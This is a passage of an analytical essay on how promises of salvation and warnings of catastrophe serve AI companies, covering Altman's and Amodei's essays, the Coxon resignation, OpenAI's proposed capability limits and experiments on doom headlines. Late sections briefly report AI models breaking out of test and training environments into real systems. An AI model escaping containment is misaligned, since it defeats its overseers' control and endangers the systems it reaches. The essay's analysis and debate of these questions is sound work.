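Even if AI leaders owe nothing to Daniel or Revelation, a story about the end of the world might still bring believers together, console them or make their work feel important, because these effects depend on what people now believe and not on where the belief came from. The objections of Shklar, Blumenberg and Jones therefore don't undermine the part of Geraci's work that relies on Chidester, since it concerns what transhumanist belief does for people. That part also suggests comparisons to make, for example with how religious groups have coped with failed prophecies.

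*Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a University of British Columbia account of psychological research, reports that people who believed divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support measures to prevent it. This finding may not apply to people who tell a similar story about AI. In most of those stories, engineers and governments control the outcome, at least until the machines take over. People who believe such a story therefore have a reason to act, by lobbying a legislator or joining a laboratory, that people who leave the outcome to God may lack.

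## What do promises of salvation do for the people building AI?

An AI company has to raise money and hire scarce staff years before it can cure a disease or end poverty. Until then, it can offer investors and recruits its current products and a promise of what will come later. Sociologists of expectations have studied how engineers in other fields managed the same wait, and argue that a promise can come to bind the people who made it.

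### How a promise becomes a commitment

Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that technology developers turn promises into requirements. OpenAI's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how this can happen.

A promise of salvation first attracts attention. In 2018 OpenAI announced that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits "all of humanity". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, credits the company with making the term "AGI" respectable among executives, investors and journalists.

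A sponsor then adopts the claim as a goal. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, partly to supply money and computing for AGI. The two companies reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, which turned a vague hope into a measurable target.

Once a sponsor commits money to a promise, rivals find it hard to ignore, even if their own engineers doubt it. Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic, in a market that *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) describes as hyper-competitive. Van Lente's example of such a contest was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Each new entrant gives the others another reason to take the promise seriously, although an entrant's spending is not in itself evidence that the promise is true.

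By this time it has become hard to give up the goal. Staff have built careers on it, sponsors have paid for equipment, and people stand to lose their reputations. Brown and Michael (2003) note in *A Sociology of Expectations* that failed expectations have severely damaged the credibility of some professions and industries. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, in a round that valued it at $300 billion. A chief executive who then announced that AGI was not coming would have had to answer to both staff and investors.

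The promise can do all this even if it is true. Chip makers long planned their products around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Each firm expected its rivals to keep to the schedule and worked to keep up, which helped make the forecast come true. The trend depended partly on the firms' decisions to meet the schedule, though Kurzweil treated such trends as independent of human choices.

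A promise that people repeat because it brings in money meets the feedback condition of the three-step test. A founder may intend to raise money this way without foreseeing how hard it will be to back out later.

### Kurzweil, Congress and Singularity University

Geraci gathered evidence of such influence years before OpenAI existed. The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, sponsored conferences with the Department of Commerce on technologies for improving human abilities. Two of the foundation's officials, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, edited the published volumes. They argued in their introduction to the 2001 conference papers that enhancing human performance should be a national priority at all levels of education.

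Bainbridge, who directed a programme on intelligent systems, also implied in a separate paper that technology would eventually offer immortality. He was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make it possible to upload minds into computers. So at least one official at a funding agency believed the full salvation story. This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts, but it does not show that the agency funded anything it would otherwise have rejected.

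Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a bill on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He described humans as a species that seeks to extend its horizons, and said "we're not staying with the limitations of biology". The bill became law in December 2003. According to Geraci, legislators wrote concerns about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines into the final text. In 2007 a congressional committee cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity in a report on nanotechnology.

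Geraci also claims that advocacy by Kurzweil and others "led to Congress doubling its spending on nanotech research". His evidence shows that legislators heard these ideas and that some found them worrying, but not that the ideas affected spending. He gives no budget figures or dates for the doubling, and he quotes no legislator who voted for the money because of Kurzweil.

The claim may be true, but so far it is only an assertion. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, three years before the law passed, so a proper test would have to separate growth that was already planned from growth that followed Kurzweil's testimony. It would also have to account for legislators who simply wanted better materials, medicines or jobs in their districts.

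Kurzweil's school, Singularity University, opened at NASA's Ames Research Park in California with funding from Google and several entrepreneurs. It offered a nine-week course for graduates and a ten-day course for executives, and used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate course. The salvation story clearly helped Kurzweil set up an institution. It is less clear that the story drew the applicants, who may have been more interested in meeting investors or in the prestige of NASA and Google.

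Geraci found much less interest in such promises when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Many people there told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although Moravec had worked there and many had read *Mind Children*. Geraci accepts that robotics research mostly does not depend on these promises, since people can build a firefighting robot without believing in mind uploading.

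He thought belief in the singularity was more common among AI researchers. But most contributors to a 2008 special report on the subject in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for professional engineers, thought a machine equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. At that time, the promises seem to have mattered more to people who founded institutions and lobbied for money than to people who built robots.

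### Altman's and Amodei's essays of 2024

By 2024 the people making the promises were also running the leading companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, on 23 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is roughly ten times as long, in October. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays and finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

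One is "self-exemption", in which a writer disclaims the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei begins by explaining that he and Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits because he wanted to concentrate on the risks and to avoid seeming like a propagandist, sounding grandiose or bringing in the cultural baggage of science fiction. He then forecasts an end to most cancers, a doubled human lifespan and an "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Barkett's example from Altman is the concession that the coming age "will not be an entirely positive story". This is a weak match, since a writer can admit risks without disclaiming the role of prophet.

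Another is "teleological naturalization", presenting AI as where history was already heading. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, followed by the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this hides the choices of particular firms and investors. Amodei argues that simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get people there sooner. He is more careful than Altman, though, and says this may be only a "statistical tendency".

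In "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a problem and then makes it part of the hopeful story. Altman grants that AI will change people's jobs, but says he does not fear that people will run out of things to do, and adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of the physical world and the need for data. He then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

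Barkett thinks the list of limits mainly makes Amodei's forecast look calculated. That seems a little unfair, because such limits are a reason to predict a tenfold speed-up rather than a far larger one. But Amodei weakens his case by adding that he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in the same period.

The remaining move is "implicit indispensability", where the writer makes his company seem necessary without praising it. Neither man mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and both shift between using "we" for humanity and for the firm. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but readers know that it is trying to build the kind of system he describes. Barkett concludes that the essay makes the firm indispensable to the future. Some readers may come to see the firm that way, while others may decide that something so important belongs in a public laboratory.

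### Does the likeness come from the firms' position?

OpenAI and Anthropic compete and differ in culture and attitude to risk, but their leaders' essays describe similar futures, which Barkett attributes partly to the firms being in the same position. Both work at the technical frontier, with enormous sums at stake, few established rules and a public that questions their motives. A firm in that position has to justify its authority over the technology, and a story about where history is heading is a good way to do so. The sociologist Beckert (2021) makes a similar point about organisations in general, arguing that their power comes largely from their ability to construct credible images of the future.

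Barkett accepts the simpler explanation that executives write such essays to support their company's valuation and keep regulators friendly, but thinks it is incomplete. In Barkett's view, an executive who writes about the fate of civilisation also helps create a new public role, the authorised steward of humanity's technological future, and then speaks in that role.

Two essays are weak evidence for a claim about institutions. Barkett concedes that imitation, coordination and market pressure may each explain part of the likeness. The essays appeared within weeks of each other, and Amodei had been a research leader at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the two men had a good deal in common besides their current jobs. Barkett also says that no other firm is in quite the same position, which leaves no similar firm to compare these two with. A comparison with people in very different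 positions would help, because a charity raising money for cancer research might well make most of the same moves.

Pérez-Urbina provides part of such a comparison by analysing 14 texts that seven technology executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed or opposed excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, then counted the labels per thousand words, giving double weight to the most central ones.

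Each text then received two scores. "Adherence" is the total points for the outlook minus the total points against it. "Balance" is the smaller of those totals divided by their sum. A text with 10 points for and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third, while a completely one-sided text has a balance of zero.

Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged some risk, and each time the writer went on to manage, justify or resolve it in technology's favour. This suggests that many writers besides Altman and Amodei acknowledge risk in this qualified way. But Pérez-Urbina rates Altman's 2024 essay among the most one-sided in the set. He calls Amodei's essay from the same year an example of "benign techno-optimism", because Amodei proposes remedies that are not mainly technical and questions whether technology brings progress by itself.

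Barkett had concluded that both men present AGI as inevitable and that their concessions make no difference. Two careful readers have reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same essay by Amodei, which is a reason to be cautious about both. Pérez-Urbina's scoring is also questionable, because a writer who acknowledges a risk gets a point against the outlook, while one who acknowledges someone else's criticism gets a point for it.

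An explanation based on position does not easily account for the changes over time. Sundar Pichai was chief executive of Google in both 2020 and 2025, yet his texts went from slightly against the outlook to strongly for it. Five of the seven authors moved in that direction. Barkett could reply that the position changed once ChatGPT had set off a race for customers and investment. That may be right, but it makes the explanation harder to tell apart from one based on ordinary commercial pressure.

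### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the only text in Pérez-Urbina's set that acknowledges no concerns. Andreessen is a founding partner of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the wealthiest venture capital firms. He declares that more technology can solve any material problem. The enemies he names include the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. He also argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

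Andreessen uses the promise of cures to hold anyone who asks for a delay responsible for the deaths of patients AI would have saved. His argument works only if AI will produce those cures and if building it faster does not kill more people than it saves. He leaves out the possibility that it will kill more, although this is his opponents' main worry. Barkett finds a gentler version of the same argument in Altman's and Amodei's essays, where the suffering of the world's poor and sick is a reason to keep building AI.

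The investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja both discussed risks, so the sample doesn't suggest that investors drop the concessions more readily than executives, even though executives have to answer to the public for their products.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks promises about AGI suit venture capitalists particularly well. These investors buy stakes in young companies that aren't yet profitable, hoping some will grow enormously. Ordinary hype is of limited use to them because it tends to end in disappointment fairly soon. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation that reach so far into an undefined future that people can hardly check them now. Such promises can sustain excitement and investment for much longer.

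Uncertainty helps sustain such a promise, because a company that promises AGI can change the definition or the date. By contrast, a company that promises a new kind of insulin will find it hard to recover if the product fails. Belsunces Gonçalves lists four uncertainties about AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Another five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

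This seems to conflict with Van Lente's account, in which promises become requirements, but both probably happen. OpenAI can leave its mission to humanity vague indefinitely, while its investors write specific sums and conditions into their agreements.

The dates that Belsunces Gonçalves cites have moved less than the theory of a constantly receding horizon suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Legg's and Hassabis's dates are only about two years apart, although they made their forecasts fourteen years apart. People can also check some of the nearer forecasts. Altman predicted in January 2025 that AI agents would soon join the workforce, and by late 2026 AI was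 writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

The link to investment is also uncertain. Belsunces Gonçalves stresses that OpenAI broke the record for private fundraising while experts still disagreed about what AGI is and whether anyone could build it. But investors may have been paying mostly for products such as ChatGPT, which had been out for about two months when Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment. Belsunces Gonçalves grants that visible progress in such products made the larger promise more credible.

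The paper is theoretical and does not try to separate these causes. It also misdates the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, placing it after a Senate hearing held that May. This small error matters because the paper's argument is about how public statements set off a wave of reactions.

### Whom did the promises persuade?

A close reading of an essay can show what its writer was trying to do, but not whether it convinced an investor, a recruit or an official. Barkett acknowledges this and leaves the reception of the two essays to later research. Pérez-Urbina also declines to make claims about audiences. Audétat (2022) points out in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that promises about AI circulate in the media on a massive scale. The people who act on a promise may therefore never have read the original.

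Anthropic is a rough test of whether promises of salvation attract investment. Google and Amazon had already invested in the company when Amodei published his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, so the essay cannot have brought in that money. By his own account, the company had avoided talking about those benefits until then. He may have described them to investors in private, or investors may have liked the company's warnings, products or researchers.

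A better test would compare companies with similar products and revenue to see whether those that made grander promises raised more money. Researchers could also show investors the same business plan with and without a passage about ending disease. Investors' internal memos would be even more revealing, because they would show whether anyone discussed AGI or only sales.

Evidence on recruitment is even weaker. The 1,200 applications to Singularity University are suggestive, but they were for a short course, not a job. Companies could ask new staff why they joined, though people may prefer to mention the mission rather than the salary. Stronger evidence would be that engineers regularly turn down higher pay elsewhere to work for a company that promises to cure disease, and stop doing so when the company no longer makes that promise.

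Officials sometimes talk about AI the way its builders do. At an international summit on AI in early 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Pérez-Urbina links the change of tone in this period to competition from China, commercial interest and rapid technical progress. Any of these could explain Vance's speech, even if no chief executive's essay influenced it.

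### The builders' reply

The builders can answer that they describe these benefits because they expect them. Hassabis has said that AGI could cure terrible diseases, lengthen healthy lives and find new sources of energy. If that is likely, the public would want to know, and it would be strange for the people with the closest view of the technology to keep quiet. Amodei's reluctance to sound like a propagandist also counts a little in his favour. Barkett does not accuse him of bad faith, and says the point is not that he or Altman is wrong about the future.

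This is a good answer to the charge of cynicism, but a sincere promise can still raise money, and that money may help sustain the promise.

As with warnings, executives' motives will be easier to judge once the promises cost them money, for example if a government took the forecasts of abundance seriously enough to demand a large share of the profits. The history of the idea gives the builders some support. Geraci notes that Moravec first wrote about uploading minds in 1978, in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Nobody was offering billions of dollars for the idea then, so money doesn't explain well where the story came from, though it may help explain why so many executives tell a version of it now.

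## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them?

Many critics think that AI companies profit when their executives warn that AI might kill everyone, even though such a warning appears to be the opposite of advertising. In these critics' view, the companies profit in much the same way as when an executive promises that AI will cure cancer, which is at least partly advertising.

### The marketing charge

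Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but presents them as dangers. For example, someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds has accepted the maker's claims about how well it works. Vinsel was mostly criticizing academics and journalists, who weren't selling the technology. Other critics have since gone further, accusing people in the AI business of spreading this kind of alarm about their own products because it is profitable.

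The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that warnings of catastrophe can serve the people who issue them. In passages quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, they accept that some signers of statements on AI risk are genuinely worried, but argue that others use the danger as "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract money. They cite Elon Musk and Sam Altman as seeking investment, and Malo Bourgon of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute as seeking research funds. They also write that nearly all "AI Doomers" consider AI development a net good. That may be true of company heads, but it is false of activists who campaign for a halt.

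The science writer Adam Becker, quoted in the same article, makes a version of this argument that depends less on motives. He thinks people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as people who predict salvation, because both persuade the public that an enormously powerful machine is coming. On this view, even *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence at all, helps the companies that are trying to build it.

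The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* "a pitch deck too", meaning that it also works like the slides founders show to investors. The essay describes five dangers: AI systems that escape control, the use of AI for mass destruction, authoritarian rule through AI, economic disruption, and extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days after it was published, Amodei's company, Anthropic, raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and within months it was reportedly seeking tens of billions more at a valuation near $1 trillion. Calling a technology the most consequential in history is a warning that also appeals to investors, and a company's moral claim to be the responsible one also sets it apart from competitors.

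These critics and others claim that warnings advertise the power of the product, present the speaker as the right person to build it, invite rules that large companies can afford to follow but small ones cannot, and draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing. Each of these four claims can be true or false independently of the others.

### The reply to the critics

The fear of AI catastrophe is older than the companies that now warn of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the danger, in 2014. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped to found OpenAI that December. OpenAI's need for investors therefore cannot have caused this belief, though it may affect how often he repeats it.

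Many of the people who warn also have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Bender and Hanna could answer that researchers need money too, as their example of Bourgon suggests. But a donation to an institute that wants to stop superintelligence doesn't help OpenAI, unless Becker is right that all talk of superintelligence helps the company. Pointing out that these people have no product therefore answers the charge of a con better than it answers Becker's claim about effects.

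Some people have also paid a price for warning, and the case that critics and defenders argued about most in 2026 was a resignation.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

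Coxon's complaint, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), was that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He did not say that the companies' safety work was fake. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but thought a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. Coxon also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

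Several people who still worked at the companies supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marks added that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed, and that competition kept them building it (Gilman, 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*).

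Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had written that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

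Sceptics called the resignation publicity. They pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked towards AGI for decades, made the fullest case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He describes Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who joined the industry and then timed his resignation with help from effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and part of it prioritises preventing human extinction. Goertzel's evidence includes a 2021 fellowship at a London college of "political technology" and a reported 2022 scholarship from a foundation that funds the movement, though he admits the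 exact sum is online gossip. He also thinks Coxon's fears are sincere.

There is fairly good evidence that the newspaper interview was planned, since an exclusive that appears 18 minutes early must have been agreed beforehand. Planning is not evidence of insincerity, because anyone who wants a warning to be heard has reason to call a journalist. The sceptics also disagree about who gained. If Coxon was helping a movement that wants to slow AI down, he was unlikely to be helping Anthropic sell it too. The theory that he was promoting the industry requires that someone at Anthropic wanted a departing employee to accuse the company of recklessness while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

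Coxon's own finances only partly support him. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still held equity in OpenAI, so his warnings would have made him richer if such warnings do raise the value of AI companies. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months by his own account, or six weeks according to some reports, so he was giving up a job he had recently started.

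The size of the response also needs explaining, because others had resigned with similar warnings. Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million views, while Coxon's first post had reached 169 million by 13 September. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. That probably mattered, but the well-placed interview may also have contributed, as may the events of that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

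### Do warnings advertise power?

The funding round that followed *The Adolescence of Technology* is weak evidence that the essay attracted the money. Investors rarely commit $30 billion within 17 days of first hearing an argument, so they had probably begun negotiating before Amodei published the essay. He might have timed it to suit them, but the New Republic offers no evidence of this beyond the dates. Parts of the essay would also be odd in a pitch to investors, because Amodei warns about extreme concentration of wealth and supports progressive taxes that many of the people buying the shares would have to pay.

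The New Republic also argues that Amodei's remedies are too modest for someone who really expects, within a year or two, systems that could destabilise civilisation. They include transparency laws, research into how models work, and coordination within the industry. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but people often respond feebly to dangers they believe in. The article also says that the companies could not stop even if their leaders wanted to, because staff would leave and investors would sue. If so, the modesty of his remedies is weak evidence about what Amodei believes.

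Amazon's Super Bowl commercial for its AI assistant, Alexa+, is a better example of a company using doom to sell something. In it, the actor Chris Hemsworth worries that the assistant will murder him, and viewers watch it do so in several ways. Religion News Service infers that the makers expect people to want the product more after watching it kill. Amazon could equally be mocking the fear to reassure customers. Either way, the commercial is very different from a chief executive saying that the danger is real.

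Reports of what executives say in private count against the idea that companies exaggerate their fears to impress the public. Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Gilman reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell heard something similar from the unnamed head of an AI company, who told him privately that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was the best available outcome, because governments would not act without one. If the fear were mainly a sales technique, executives would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. This evidence is suggestive at most, since it consists of one former employee's word and one second-hand anecdote.

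An experiment by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, gives the advertising claim a little support. People who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity rated it more capable of causing that kind of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. So warnings do make AI seem more powerful in one respect, but this may not lead anyone to buy a subscription or shares. A reader who thinks a product could end the world may well want less to do with it.

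### The responsible builder

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, has "long pitched itself" as the more safety-minded of the leading AI firms, according to the Associated Press. Warnings of catastrophe help it do this, because caution only sets a company apart if the technology is seen as dangerous.

Malinowski's Trobriand myths supported a right that other islanders recognised. Here the claimed right is to build a dangerous system on the ground that others would build it less carefully. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, according to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hubinger seems to accept the argument, since he still works at the company despite thinking it has no adequate plan. Coxon rejected it. He said that Anthropic had largely provoked the latest race to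 build self-improving AI because its leaders believed the race was inevitable, and that this had pushed OpenAI into dropping projects such as its video generator Sora. If he is right, the story about less careful rivals helped to create the race it describes. The story appears to work as a charter for at least some of Anthropic's staff, but there is much less evidence that customers or governments accept it.

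Other companies want the same reputation. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and give up human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which makes the proposal a clear example of the story that AI will lead to either ruin or paradise.

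They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if it gives each a probability of one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower scores are better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before.

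Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It describes a model only after pretraining, so it misses what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, when developers train it to solve problems and write code. Companies could also game the measure, and a cap on it would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

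The proposal has required little of OpenAI so far. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and offering to restrain oneself later, if everyone else does too, is an easy way to get good publicity. But OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost", when an AI agent got out of a sealed training environment. Both companies also published figures that AI developers rarely share. Kaplan's objections are technical and look sensible, though they also leave Anthropic free of any limit for now.

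Amodei has complained about this competition for the role of responsible builder. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning a few days before OpenAI's proposal. Outsiders have trouble telling who deserves the role. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a safety argument, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would also want the evidence removed.

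### Rules that favour large companies

Suppose a law required every AI developer to pay $10 million for an audit. A company worth hundreds of billions would hardly notice, while a start-up might have to close. A large company could therefore gain from a rule that also cost it money. Whether it does depends on the rule's details, especially which developers it covers.

OpenAI's early proposals mostly exempted small developers. In *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever called for public oversight of the most powerful systems, but did not want similar standards for "technology far below this bar". That would have spared start-ups, but also OpenAI's own products of the time. The request therefore fits a different suspicion better, that the company wanted strict rules for systems that did not exist yet and light ones for those it was selling.

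Critics have also suspected Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a ban would remove a source of cheap competition. In July 2026 Anthropic was absent from a letter supporting open models that Nvidia, Palantir and OpenAI had signed. *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the company had never advocated a ban, although he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Declining to sign the letter does not show that Anthropic lobbied for a ban, so on this evidence the suspicion is unproven.

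Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, is more awkward for the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. The bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. He takes the danger of AI very seriously, so he has no interest in dismissing the warnings as marketing. But overriding state law would relieve every AI company that operates nationally, including small ones, so it would benefit the industry more than its leaders.

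Amodei's latest requests would bind Anthropic more tightly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles that include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Audits might burden small firms more, but a speed limit would mostly restrain the leading company and give the others time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for a speed limit unless it expected never to get one.

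### Do warnings distract from present harms?

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later agreed that such fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers. If these fears do distract policymakers, AI companies benefit, because the present harms come from products they already sell.

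*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps between the steps of the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from current harms. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. But ChatGPT could have caused both, and extra investment would not by itself make anyone neglect biased software. The paper allows that warnings could distract if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not exist, and explicitly played down current harms. Amodei's January essay does not fit that description, since it also covers lost jobs and concentrated wealth.

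Hoes and Gilardi tested whether ordinary readers are distracted in this way. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the New York Times.

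Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, its benefits, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

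| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
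| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment, so it was probably chance, although the third experiment included no Britons. In the first experiment, the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

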